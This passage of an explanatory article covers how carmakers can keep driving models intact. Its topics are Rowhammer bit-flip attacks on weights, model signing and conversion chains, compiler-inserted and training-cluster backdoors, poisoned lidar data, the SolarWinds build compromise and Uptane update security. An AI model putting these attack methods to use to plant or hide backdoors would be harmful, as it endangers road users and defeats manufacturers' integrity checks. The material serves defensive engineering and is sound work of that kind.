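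Rowhammer would be most useful to someone who controls a minor program, such as a web browser, on a computer that also runs the driving software. Li and colleagues note that earlier researchers had caused bit flips from JavaScript, the language of web pages, and through network connections. Even with a hypervisor, two operating systems' memory rows may be physically adjacent. A carmaker that runs entertainment and driving software on one computer would also have to separate their memory rows, for example by leaving unused rows between them.

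Vulnerability also depends on the type of memory. The attacks succeeded on DDR3, DDR4 and the GDDR6 graphics memory of the workstation cards. The RTX 3080 also has GDDR6 but showed no flips in the GPUHammer tests, so results can differ even for the same type of memory. The low threshold for LPDDR4 suggests that low-power memory isn't inherently safer, but only a test on a particular driving computer can show how vulnerable that computer is.

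The attacker also needs a weak cell in the right position. One gigabyte contains 262,144 blocks of 4 kilobytes, and a chosen bit of the model has a fixed position within its block. Abumandour and colleagues cite tests of 40 DDR4 modules, in which a median of 33 bits per million could flip. If weak cells are spread evenly, the number of suitable blocks is about

262,144 × 33 / 1,000,000 ≈ 8.7.

An attacker would then almost certainly find one. On the least vulnerable module, with 0.11 weak bits per million, the expected number is 0.03, so the attempt would nearly always fail. CoarseHammer would still have at least a 95% chance of flipping a bit there, because it can use so many different bits.

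A flipped bit lasts only until the computer reloads the model, so the attacker would have to repeat the attack after every restart. Rowhammer is therefore an unlikely way to alter the model in a driving computer that runs only the manufacturer's software, though it is more plausible where apps or web pages share the memory.

### Flips without an attacker

Radiation and ageing components can flip the same bits by accident. Most such flips do little harm to an 8-bit model. Abumandour and colleagues flipped up to 64 random bits in each of six small networks, and typical accuracy hardly changed in five of them. In the sixth, a speech-recognition network that stores nearly 10% of its bits in 32-bit numbers, accuracy fell to chance level in a third of runs.

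Models with 32-bit weights are more exposed. One bit in 32 is the top exponent bit, and the GPUHammer paper cites earlier work in which flipping that bit did serious damage for almost half of the weights. Roughly

1/32 × 1/2 ≈ 1.6%

of random flips in the weights would therefore seriously damage such a model. Error-correcting memory suits these accidents well, since independent faults rarely hit the same 16 bytes before the hardware can correct the first. A carmaker thus has a reason to pay for it even if it considers Rowhammer far-fetched.

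### Other defences and their cost

The computer can also repeat the hash check while the model runs. It hashes the weights when it loads them, then hashes them again at regular intervals and compares the results. Li and colleagues object that an attacker can flip a bit between checks, and that frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth.

The extra load from checking the weights repeatedly may be acceptable for a model of METEOR's size. Its 54 million weights take up about 54 megabytes at one byte each, so checking them all every second means reading 54 megabytes per second. A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in a second, so it could drive about that far with an altered weight before the next check began. Ten checks a second would shorten this to 3 metres but require reading 540 megabytes per second. The check also has to cover the biases and the compiled program.

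Another approach is to encode the weights so that an attacker doesn't know what a stored bit means. Suppose the computer secretly moves the bits of each weight three places to the left, and bits that fall off the left end return on the right. It then stores 5, or 00000101, as 00101000. An attacker who flips the leftmost stored bit gets 10101000, which the computer decodes as 00010101, or 21. This is still wrong, but much closer to 5 than the −123 that the same flip would produce without the encoding.

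In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) hide the location of the vulnerable bits instead. Their software inserts dummy operations at random places in the model or program, which moves those bits to new addresses and turns an aimed flip into a random one. To test how harmless random changes are, they reversed each of 154,554 conditional jumps in a mathematics library, the points where the program chooses between two paths. Only 85 of the changes reduced a model's accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. They report that the dummy operations add little delay and don't reduce accuracy. Obfuscation may protect less against CoarseHammer, which doesn't depend on hitting one particular bit.

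The table lists further methods. The first three costs come from Yan and colleagues' survey of earlier work, and the last from Roy and colleagues.

| Defence | How it works | Reported cost | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker network (DeepDyve) | A smaller network does the same task, and the main one repeats its calculation if they disagree | 9.1% more computation | The repeat uses the same damaged model |
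| Decoy weights (NeuroPots) | Deliberately vulnerable weights attract the attack, and the computer checks them and restores a clean copy | 9.7% more time; 1.4% accuracy | Does not protect the program |
| One-bit weights (BIN) | Part of the model uses weights with only two possible values | 4.1% accuracy | Does not protect the program |
| Avoiding weak memory | The computer keeps the model out of blocks with known weak cells | 7% to 61% of memory on the three modules tested | Needs a complete map of weak cells |

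In tests by Abumandour and colleagues, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs after a CoarseHammer attack but could not restore the right answers. In a car, flagging would still be useful if it made the computer reload the model or hand control back to the driver. Limiting each layer's output to its normal range did not reduce CoarseHammer's success, because the 8-bit models already had nearly the same limits.

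NVIDIA's guidance from August 2026 no longer relies on error correction alone. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared research computers, NVIDIA also advises operators to restrict which memory the graphics chip can reach and to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets. Monitoring corrected errors could warn a carmaker early, because an attacker searching for weak memory cells is likely to cause many harmless bit flips before altering the model.

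## How can a manufacturer prove that the released model is the one it validated?

A manufacturer can prove this by showing that the file it released has the same hash as the file that passed its tests. The comparison works only if the tests used the final file, because engineers convert a model several times between training and the car, and each conversion changes the hash. The proof also depends on who can sign a release, because the wrong file can look like the right one once it is signed.

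### How model signing works

METEOR's list of checksums can't stop someone who replaces both the model and the list. Model signing adds a signature to such a list. The main open specification is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe its format. The publisher's software takes three steps:

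1. It computes a hash of every file in the model package, including weights and settings.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model files stay as they were.

The recipient's software checks the signature, hashes each file again and compares the results with the manifest. The model passes only if every file matches, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI. The recipient also has to decide beforehand whose signatures to accept.

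One signature covers the whole list because the files depend on one another. Suppose a carmaker signs the weights and the camera settings separately, then changes the camera order and releases new versions of both. Someone could combine the new weights with the old settings, and each file would still have a genuine signature. If a signed manifest listed both new files, the old settings file would not match it.

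Signing only the weights leaves the templates and settings around the model unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through them. Signing the whole release package, and checking it when the model runs, would prevent the attack. But a carmaker can't put everything in one manifest for the whole fleet, because calibration data differ from car to car and need separate protection.

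Hashing takes longer for larger models, and engineers have to repeat it each time they convert a model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes hashing as impractical on ordinary processors for the largest models, which exceed a terabyte. A driving model like METEOR is far smaller, so the delay should hardly matter.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used OMS to sign every model of its own that it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* uses DashCamNet, a dashcam model, as its worked example. According to OpenSSF, Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has tried a version that signs models automatically when their developers upload them. NGC and Kaggle distribute models, so a carmaker that downloads a network from one of them can check what it received, but it still has to sign whatever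 it makes from that network. There is little public evidence that carmakers use OMS for the models in their cars, though they may have their own signing schemes.

### Why conversion breaks the comparison

Suppose a trained weight is 0.1234 and engineers quantise it with a scale of 0.01. The converted file stores the whole number 12, which stands for 0.12. The engineers intended this change, but the converted file's hash is unrelated to the original's. A signature on the trained weights therefore can't show whether the file in the car was made from those weights.

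*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) measured how often an outsider could check this step for compressed language models. Of the 200 most-downloaded packages in one popular format on Hugging Face, 198 contained a suitable file. To repeat a conversion exactly, an outsider needs the original weights, the compression recipe, any sample data used to tune it, and details of the software environment. None of the 198 recorded the full software environment, partly because the file format has no field for it.

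Small details of that environment can change the result. Some programs round after a multiplication and again after the following addition, while others do both operations first and round once. With three significant digits, the calculation 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives

5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01

with the extra rounding and

5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088

without it. Such a difference can lead the compression software to choose another scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored file.

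Liu and Tsai tested four packages and could not reproduce any of the files in the main 4-bit format from the published information alone. When they supplied the rounding setting and the missing parts of the recipe, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another. One rounding setting gave identical files on every platform tested and made the language model's predictions only 0.06% worse by a standard measure. A carmaker has an advantage over these outsiders because it can require whoever runs the conversion to record everything.

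Accepting a file that is merely close to the expected one would be risky. Harmless differences between environments could hide tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights if the changes were spread evenly, and the statistical test missed a targeted change altogether. In a model of METEOR's size, 0.2% would be 108,000 weights, whereas OneFlip needs to change only one.

Compilation is harder to repeat, because NVIDIA's TensorRT compiler can choose different routines in each build. Developers can save its choices in a file called a timing cache and reuse them in a later build, according to NVIDIA's *Advanced Topics*. Even with the same routines, a carmaker would still have to test whether the complete compiled files match.

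A compiler can also change how a model behaves. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes networks designed with a backdoor that had no effect until an unmodified compiler processed them. Four backdoor detectors found nothing before compilation. After compilation, the trigger worked every time on six models, and the compiled networks gave the same answers as the originals on all the ordinary inputs tested.

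The same team looked for accidental cases in 100 popular public models and found that compilation changed the answer on some inputs in 31 of them. The team started from inputs on which the model was already almost undecided between two answers, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. The deliberate attack is the stronger reason to examine the compiled file. Repeating the ordinary tests after compilation would not have exposed the attack, because the answers on ordinary inputs stayed the same.

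### Linking the tested file to the released file

The simplest method is to compile the model first and then validate the exact file that will go into the car. The testers put the file's hash in their signed report, and the release team signs a file only if it has that hash. Nobody has to reproduce the compilation, because the file doesn't change after the test.

This takes more work if a carmaker uses several kinds of driving computer, because NVIDIA's in-car operating system doesn't support its option for making compiled files portable. A carmaker with three types of computer would therefore have to test and sign at least three compiled files.

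The manufacturer also has to make sure the file is complete. TensorRT can produce a compiled file without most of its weights and add them when the program first starts. It can also replace the weights in an existing compiled file if the developers enabled that option when they built it. In either case, the signature on the compiled file doesn't cover the new weights, so the manufacturer has to sign those too and the car has to check them.

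Validating the final file doesn't reveal where it came from. If an intruder altered the weights just before compilation, the testers would validate the altered model, and a well-made backdoor would pass their tests. A signed record of each conversion connects the released file to the training run. The table shows these records for an invented model, with each hash shortened to two characters.

| Step | Input | Output | Other details in the signed record |
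|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Data 5c | Weights a1 | Training program, settings, software versions |
| Compression | a1 | b7 | Method, sample data, tool version, rounding setting |
| Compilation | b7 | c4 | Compiler version, chip type, timing cache |
| Validation | c4 | Test report | Test data, results, camera settings |
| Release | c4 and test report | Signed release | Names of the approvers |

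If someone swaps the compressed weights for another file with hash d9, the compilation record will begin with d9 instead of b7, visibly breaking the chain. An intruder who controls the compilation computer could still write b7 in the record. The manufacturer can detect this by repeating the compilation on a separate computer, provided the build is reproducible.

The company that converts a model can't prove that the released version matches the validated one by signing its own result because, as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file. Someone else has to repeat the conversion, which requires the original weights, and a supplier may refuse to give those to a carmaker. The two companies could then ask an independent laboratory to repeat it, or run the conversion in protected hardware that signs a record of which program processed which files.

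No one can check training by repeating it and comparing the resulting weights. Graphics chips finish their calculations in varying order, and the tiny rounding differences this causes accumulate over millions of steps, so two identical training runs produce different weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) suggests repeating the steps that give the same result every time and comparing hashes of their outputs. For training itself, the manufacturer would need trustworthy evidence of what happened during the run.

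### Bills of materials for AI models

An AI bill of materials collects this evidence in a machine-readable list of a model's components, data sources and versions. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the libraries in a program. A plain list is only as reliable as the person who wrote it, so two recent systems add hashes and signatures.

*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate signed records for training data, training code, weights, settings and the software that runs the model. Each record contains hashes and versions, and links connect the weights to the data and code that produced them. If somebody changes one of these components after signing, its hash no longer matches the one in the record. The links also let a carmaker that learns of a flaw in a training library look up which of its models depended on that library.

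Safronov and colleagues list detecting poisoned training data as one of TAIBOM's uses, but hashes can detect only changes made after someone signed the data. In the Mirage attack on lidar detectors, the doctored recordings could enter the data set before the first signature, and every later hash would match.

Very large data sets are another difficulty. Hashing a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, at one gigabyte per second would take

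1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

on one computer, though many computers could share the work. Safronov and colleagues suggest signing only a sample of the data, which weakens the protection. If a manufacturer had hashed a random tenth of the clean frames and an attacker then altered 16, as many as in one Mirage test, without knowing which frames were in the sample, the chance that all 16 were outside it would be about

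0.9<sup>16</sup> ≈ 19%.

TAIBOM comes with a software toolkit, but its paper gives no measurements of the time or storage it needs. The comparison with older formats is qualitative and was made by TAIBOM's own developers.

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead of a system that makes the training platform responsible for the model's bill of materials. An engineer submits a data set, a starting model and settings, but can't run other code on the platform. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and results, records the software environment, and signs the bill of materials. An engineer who later changes the model or its reported test scores can't produce a matching bill of materials without the platform's key.

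Creating the record took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, which added about 3% to a 13-second training job and 0.2% to a 231-second one. The time stayed nearly constant because the longer jobs went through the same data more often, so the amount of data to hash did not grow. The results therefore give little indication of how long the step would take with a carmaker's much larger collection of recordings. The record took up little space compared with the data and the model.

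Vandendriessche and colleagues describe AIBoMGen as a proof of concept that isn't ready for production. It covers only training, so it can't verify the later compression and compilation. It supports only approved types of training job, whereas developers of driving models usually need their own programs. Poisoned data in a valid format pass its checks. It signs everything with a single key, and an intruder who stole that key or broke out of the restricted training environment could create false records.

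Wider adoption will probably depend on tools that create these records automatically. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with ordinary software bills of materials, and they identify updating the lists by hand as a major barrier.

### Controls on insiders and signing keys

An employee who can train a model, choose the release file and sign it could single-handedly put any model on the road. Manufacturers can prevent this by separating duties so that the engineers who train the model have no access to the signing system, the testers can read the file but not change it, and nobody can approve their own release request. SLSA, a set of graded guidelines for securing software production, now covers protecting source code during development. The same protections should cover the training program and the conversion scripts.

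Requiring two people to approve a release also catches honest mistakes, if both of them check it. If each reviewer overlooks one wrong file in 20, two working independently would both overlook one in 400, but if the second trusts the first, the figure stays at one in 20. A copy-and-paste error like Rivian's could also get past two people who looked at the same wrong link. Each reviewer should therefore compare the hash in the release request with the one in the test report. The signing system can also make this comparison and reject any file that has no test report.

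NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so the signature doesn't reveal earlier changes. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends also signing a model when training ends, because an insider could alter it between then and the final signing.

Manufacturers can keep the private signing key in a hardware security module, which the OMS tools support. This device signs files without releasing the key, so an employee can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. The device can also limit who may request a signature, but it will sign a harmful file if the request comes from an authorised person or computer.

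A log of every signature helps the manufacturer discover such misuse, as long as nobody can edit the log unnoticed. One way to expose edits is to make each entry's check value depend on the previous one. In a toy version, the computer starts from 0, doubles the previous check value, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Entries of 12, 30 and 5 give check values of 12, 54 and 16. If someone later changes the first entry to 13, the check values become 13, 56 and 20. Anyone who wrote down the original 16 can then tell that the log has changed.

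Real logs use cryptographic hashes. Outsiders have to keep copies of the latest value, because otherwise whoever runs the log could edit an entry and recalculate the whole sequence. Sigstore, an open-source signing project that OMS supports, keeps a public log. Google (2025) explains that this prevents a publisher from secretly giving different users different models. Publishers can also watch the log for signatures they didn't expect, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*. A carmaker that doesn't want competitors to see its release activity can run a private log, but then it needs someone outside the release team to keep the copies.

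### SolarWinds

The attack on the software company SolarWinds shows how a harmful release can get a valid signature without anyone stealing the key. Intruders got into the system that built Orion, the company's program for managing computer networks, and installed malware there. Every second, the malware checked whether the company was compiling Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original after the compiler finished, as CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes. The malware also checked that its version matched the expected source file, because a failed build would have prompted the developers to investigate.

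A developer who inspected the source code after the build would have found the genuine file, but the compiled program contained about 4,000 lines of hostile code, and SolarWinds signed it as usual. According to Krebs on Security (2021), the intruders had put harmless test code in an October 2019 update, and by February 2020 they were inserting the backdoor.

Customers began receiving the backdoored software in March 2020, and the security company FireEye revealed the attack on 13 December, according to Pearce's *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*. The signature falsely reassured customers for about nine months. SecurityWeek reports that only a few hundred of them appear to have received further attack tools, so the intruders used a widely distributed update to reach a much smaller group of targets.

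The Coalition for Secure AI cites SolarWinds as an example of a leaked signing key. CrowdStrike's account of the malware contradicts this, and Microsoft also concluded that the intruders probably added the code before the final build stages, which include signing. Moving the key into a hardware security module would not have stopped this attack, because SolarWinds itself signed the altered software.

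Building Orion again on a clean computer might have exposed the backdoor, since the genuine source code would have produced a different program from the one released. A carmaker could likewise repeat a model's compression on a second computer and compare the results, and do the same for compilation if it can make the builds repeatable. The second computer should get its tools separately, because two computers with the same corrupted compiler would produce the same corrupted file.

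Attackers still target build systems. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in early 2026, attackers exploited a compromised component in the build system of LiteLLM, a software package for AI applications, to publish a version that stole passwords and keys. They warn that a single build system may produce software packages, export models and control what goes into service, so one intrusion can affect all three.

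### A correctly signed model can still be dangerous

The Coalition for Secure AI states that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness. The publisher can include test results in the signed information, but these cover only the situations tested. A model with a rarely triggered backdoor could still have an accurate test report, an unbroken chain of conversion records and a valid signature.

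Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case in which none of the records would help. An attacker takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored model, and the cluster signs the usual statement about how it trained the model. Retraining on clean computers would not reveal the attack, because the weights would differ even without one. The manufacturer would need to protect the cluster and search the finished model for backdoors, using the limited methods available.

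Signed records become more useful once someone has found a problem. Suppose a supplier discovers that an intruder altered one of its data sets in March. A carmaker with complete records can identify every model trained on that data set since then, and every compiled file made from those models. Without the records, it might have to suspect every model the supplier had provided. But the signatures on the affected releases remain mathematically valid. Safronov and colleagues leave revoking trust in such components to future work, so a carmaker that uses TAIBOM would need its own way to make cars reject them.

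## How do updates put the right model in the right vehicle?

Because a valid signature doesn't show that a model is current or meant for a particular car, the update system has to check both.

### From the server to the driving computer

Suppose a carmaker has validated and signed a new pedestrian detector. Under Uptane, an open security framework designed for vehicle updates, it reaches the car in six steps:

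1. Each control unit in the car signs a report with the name, length and hash of the software it is running. One computer, the Primary, collects these reports and sends them to the carmaker.
2. The carmaker's server checks the reports against a database of the car's parts and works out which files the car needs.
3. The server signs an instruction that assigns each file to a control unit by serial number.
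4. The Primary downloads the instruction and the files, and checks the signatures and hashes.
5. The driving computer checks its own file again and installs it when conditions are safe, for example when the car is parked.
6. The driving computer signs a new report, so the carmaker can see what it installed.

The reports in the first step can also reveal a wrong model that arrived some other way, such as in a spare part with incorrect software. But an attacker who has extracted a control unit's secret key can sign a false report.

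*zk-ScalHard* (2026) describes the checking of these reports as a bottleneck, because a car with 100 control units sends 100 signatures each time. If 500,000 such cars reported once a day, the server would have to check on average

500,000 × 100 / 86,400 ≈ 579 signatures per second.

Ordinary servers can handle that, although many cars reporting at once would create higher peaks.

It is unclear how many carmakers use Uptane. *zk-ScalHard* calls it the current industry standard, but Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, who used formal proofs to check its security, say it is widely considered the next de facto standard. Uptane has no official software, so each carmaker has to buy or write an implementation, which can be faulty even if the design is sound.

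### Two repositories and four roles

Uptane divides the server's work between two repositories. The Image repository lists every approved file and gives all cars the same information. People manage it and keep its most important signing keys offline. The Director repository selects the files for each car. It has to respond to each car automatically, so its everyday keys must stay online, where an intruder can use them. A computer in the car that does full verification installs a file only if both repositories give the same length and hash for it, so an intruder in the Director can choose among approved files but can't add a new one.

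Four roles in each repository sign different information. The last column shows how many keys Uptane's deployment guide suggests for the Image repository.

| Role | What it signs | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all four roles | 5 of 8 |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file | 3 of 4 |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the file lists belong together | 1 of 2 |
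| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest | 1 of 2 |

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any given Targets key, and each theft is independent. The chance of getting at least three of the four is

4 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.05%,

about a hundredth of the risk with a single key. This benefit largely disappears if all four keys are in the same safe.

A carmaker can let a supplier sign files for the control units the supplier makes. The carmaker can also require several parties to sign the same file. For example, cars could accept a supplier's model only if the carmaker's test team had signed it too.

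### What stolen keys allow

*Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) analysed what an attacker gains with each additional set of keys. The original design had one repository, and the table applies the analysis to the current design, which has two. It assumes that the attacker can intercept the car's network traffic and that the driving computer checks both repositories. Each row adds to the powers in the rows above.

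| Keys the attacker has | What the attacker can now do |
|---|---|
| None | Read unencrypted updates, block updates, or let only some control units receive theirs |
| Director's online keys | Order incompatible combinations of genuine files, or tell cars that nothing new exists |
| Image repository's Timestamp and Snapshot keys | Combine file lists that do not belong together |
| A supplier's keys | Install any model on that supplier's control units |
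| Enough of the carmaker's Targets keys | Install any model on any control unit |
| Enough Root keys for both repositories | Replace everyone else's keys and extend expiry dates indefinitely |

Someone who wants to install a backdoored model therefore has to steal keys from several places. But Uptane lets small control units check only the Director's list. An attacker with the Director's key and access to the car's internal network could install malicious software on such a unit. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend that safety-critical units do the full check. A driving computer has plenty of processing power for this, but a camera with its own small processor may not.

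Recovery from the theft of Director keys can be slow. The carmaker can use the Root keys to cancel the stolen keys over the air, but the Uptane project still advises the carmaker to consider bringing every vehicle into a workshop for inspection.

Uptane doesn't cover malware inside a trusted package or an intrusion into the build system. If a carmaker signs a backdoored model, as SolarWinds signed its altered software, Uptane will deliver it to the right cars.

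### Attacks with genuine files

In a replay attack, also called a rollback attack, the attacker sends an old model with a known weakness. Uptane gives each file a release counter, and the car rejects any file whose counter is lower than the last one it accepted. The signed lists have version numbers too, so an attacker can't simply replay an old list.

Mixing attacks exploit files that work separately but not together. Suppose a new camera program sends images at twice the previous resolution, and only the new detector can read them. If an attacker lets the camera update through but blocks the detector's, the detector stops working properly even though both files are genuine. The Director can catch this when the car next reports, because the hashes of the two files don't match the combination it ordered. It should also hold back any update that could conflict with what the car may still be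 running.

An attacker who controls the Director could directly order the car to install incompatible versions. To prevent this, the carmaker can put a list of compatible versions, signed with offline keys, in the Image repository and have the car check that list as well.

Sending a model meant for another sensor set is harder to block. Uptane recommends that the signed file information include a hardware identifier, which the car compares with its own. But this identifier normally describes a type of control unit, not the cameras connected to it. If a carmaker fits the same driving computer to a saloon and a van, both could accept the same model even though their cameras are at different heights. To prevent this, the carmaker would need to give each camera layout its own identifier or add the layout to the compatibility list. Workshops also have to report replaced parts, or the server may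 choose a model for a camera the car no longer has.

An attacker can withhold an update without forging a file, either by blocking the connection or by resending the last signed list so that the car wrongly registers as up to date. Expiry dates limit how long an old list can be reused. The Uptane project suggests that the Director's everyday lists expire after about a day and Root lists after about a year. When the Director replies that there is nothing new, the reply must also name the vehicle, or an attacker could record it from one car and send it to another.

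Expiry dates work only if the car's clock is correct. An attacker who sets the clock back can make an old list look valid, and one who sets it forward can make the car reject every current list. The project advises against using GPS as the secure time source because attackers can easily fake its civilian signals.

Even with a correct clock, a car that can't get the update keeps running the old detector, because a control unit should still start its installed software after the lists expire. Otherwise, a car left in an underground garage might not work. The carmaker can see that the car has stopped reporting, but can't tell whether somebody is blocking it or it is just out of range.

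### Two storage slots

A driving computer with two storage slots runs the current software from one while it writes the update to the other. At the next start, it checks the new copy and switches to it if the check passes. If the download was damaged or someone replaced it with random data, the computer keeps using the old copy. Kuppusamy and colleagues note that a computer can save space by storing only the changed blocks, though this probably helps less with a retrained model, because most of its weights may have changed.

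The computer can also return to the old copy automatically if the new software fails to start properly. This protects against a broken model file, but not against a model that loads normally and fails to detect cyclists. To catch that, the computer also needs to test the model's output, for example on a few stored images with known answers.

### Releasing a model in stages

The Uptane project recommends trying updates on reserved vehicles before releasing them to customers. The carmaker can then widen the release gradually, because the Director can give different cars different instructions. If the first stage covers 1% of a 500,000-car fleet, a bad model reaches

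0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000 cars

before the carmaker decides whether to continue. If it finds the fault in time, the other 495,000 never get the model.

Whether a staged rollout reveals a fault depends on how often the fault occurs. Suppose an update goes to 5,000 cars for two weeks before it reaches the full fleet of 500,000, and each car drives for one hour a day. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours will appear about five times on the first day. One that occurs once in 100,000 hours will appear only 0.7 times on average in the two weeks, so there is about a 50% chance that nobody sees it. Across the full fleet, it would then occur about five times a day. A backdoor would not show up at any stage if nobody had used its trigger yet.

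The carmaker should also make sure that the first stage includes cars with every sensor set, because a random sample can miss a rare one. If 100 cars in the fleet have an unusual camera layout, a random 1% of the fleet has a 37% chance of including none of them.

Software faults can stay hidden long after a wide release. According to AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, an unofficial tally, Volvo recalled 413,151 cars in May 2025 to fix their rear-view camera software. In December, when about 93% of the cars had already received that fix, Volvo replaced it with a different one. Polestar needed three attempts to fix the camera software in 27,816 cars. The tally doesn't link either case to a neural network.

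Releasing an update in stages offers little protection against an intruder who controls the Director, because the Director decides which cars belong to each stage. The intruder could send any approved file to the whole fleet at once.

### Blocking old versions while keeping a way back

When a carmaker discovers that a new model is dangerous, it may want to restore the previous one within hours, but the check that stops an attacker from installing an old model also prevents the carmaker from doing so.

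A carmaker could avoid the conflict by never raising the release counter, so that cars accept every approved version. The Uptane project advises against this because an intruder in the Director could then install any old model still on the approved list. It prefers raising the counter whenever a car must not return to an earlier version, and signing a new permission if the carmaker later needs an older file.

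Suppose version 1 of a model overlooks cyclists at dusk. Version 2 fixes this, and version 3 fixes another dangerous fault but turns out to brake for shadows. The carmaker decides that version 2 is the safest of the three and signs a new list that gives version 2 a counter of 4.

| Version | Original counter | Counter in the new list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

A car running version 3 will now accept version 2, because version 2's new counter, 4, is higher than version 3's counter, 3. The car will still reject version 1, and once it has gone back to version 2, it will also reject version 3. If the carmaker had given version 2 a counter of 3 instead, an intruder in the Director could switch cars back to version 3, because Uptane accepts equal counters.

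The model file doesn't change, so its hash still matches the one in the original test report. The carmaker signs only the new list, and a car that still has version 2 in its second slot might not need to download the model again. An intruder in the Director can't grant this permission, because signing it requires the offline Targets keys.

Those offline keys also slow the carmaker down, since three of the four key holders may have to be available on a Sunday night. If a new version fixes nothing dangerous, the carmaker can give it the same counter value as the previous version. The Director can then return vehicles to the previous version immediately, but an intruder who controls the Director can do the same.

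Kumar (2026), in *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G*, tested the effect of delaying a rollback in a simulated mobile network. The network switched to new AI controllers and returned to the old one when performance dropped. An immediate return cut the total shortfall in service from 47.0 to 20.5 units, but a delay of five control steps left it at 46.3. The steps don't correspond to any particular time in a car, so the result shows only that a correct rollback can come too late to help. Kumar also notes that blocking a valid rollback can do as much harm as forging one.

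Automatic return needs an exception to the counter rule. The car should raise its stored counter only after the new version has started and passed its tests. If it raised the counter at installation, it would reject the old copy in its second slot.

### Which driver-assistance computers can carmakers update remotely?

None of this helps if the driving computer can't receive updates over the air. Business Motoring's *Software-defined vehicles risk cyberattack, safety systems cannot be fixed remotely* reports the eSync Alliance's claim that fixing a flaw in a brake, steering or driver-assistance controller often requires a workshop visit. The alliance is an industry group with a remote-update system to sell, so it benefits if carmakers believe this.

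Independent sources partly support the claim. S&P Global's *Automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates landscape* (2026) reports that most vehicles get only occasional updates to maps, infotainment or the communications unit. Most available software updates still need a service centre, a USB drive or an SD card. IEA's *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles* (2026) finds that only battery electric models currently combine extensive remote updates with a zonal design, in which a few central computers replace many separate controllers. Many other carmakers have merged some functions but kept dedicated controllers for safety-critical or older systems.

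Figures for remote updates in general look much better, but they may count cars that can update only their maps, so they are weak evidence that a car's driving computer can be updated remotely. JATO's *What global adoption trends for SDVs reveal about automotive competition* covers 45 markets in the first half of 2026 and finds over-the-air functions in nearly 90% of battery-electric cars and about 49% of combustion cars. Jalopnik's *Automakers Are Changing How They Roll Out Over-The-Air Updates* (2026) reports that 94% of more than 450 million connected vehicles have built-in wireless for updates, and that carmakers can fix about 70% of software-related recalls remotely.

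Recall data show what carmakers have actually fixed. According to NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026), remote updates provided all or part of the remedy for 4.4 million of the 29.3 million vehicles recalled in the United States in 2025:

4,404,887 / 29,262,623 ≈ 15%.

This understates what remote updates can do for software, because no update can replace a broken part. Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds* cites almost 8.2 million vehicles in software and electronics recalls that year. Dividing NHTSA's 4.4 million by that number gives about 54%, but this is only a rough estimate because the two sources may classify recalls differently.

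A few large recalls can also make remote-update coverage look wider than it is. AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* found that carmakers could fix only 15 of 39 software recalls remotely, but those 15 covered 82% of the vehicles. Carscoops reports that in 2024 Tesla resolved 99.2% of its recalls over the air, while Stellantis did so for only one of 72. NHTSA's figures suggest that this one recall covered more than a million vehicles.

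The use of remote remedies can change quickly. NHTSA counted 391 Ford vehicles with a full or partial remote remedy in 2024 and about 2.4 million in 2025, more than half of that year's total.

None of these sources gives a separate figure for driver-assistance controllers. The alliance's claim is probably right for many conventional cars, but it doesn't hold for companies such as Tesla that routinely update their driving software over the air.

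## What can detect a wrong model once the car is driving?

If a wrong model gets past the checks on signing, updating and start-up, only its behaviour can reveal it. The driving computer can test the model on images with known answers, compare its output with data from other sensors, or limit the steering and braking it can request. The manufacturer can look for unusual events across the fleet. These measures work best against a model that is plainly wrong, and much less well against one with a backdoor whose trigger hasn't appeared.

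### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the driving computer runs the model on a few stored images at start-up and compares the results with stored answers. Suppose a car has 20 such images, and a workshop has installed another car's model, which gives a different answer on one image in five. The chance of catching it is

1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup> ≈ 99%.

Now suppose the model is the right one except for a backdoor that changes one ordinary answer in 1,000. Unless one of the images happens to contain the trigger, the chance falls to

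1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup> ≈ 2%.

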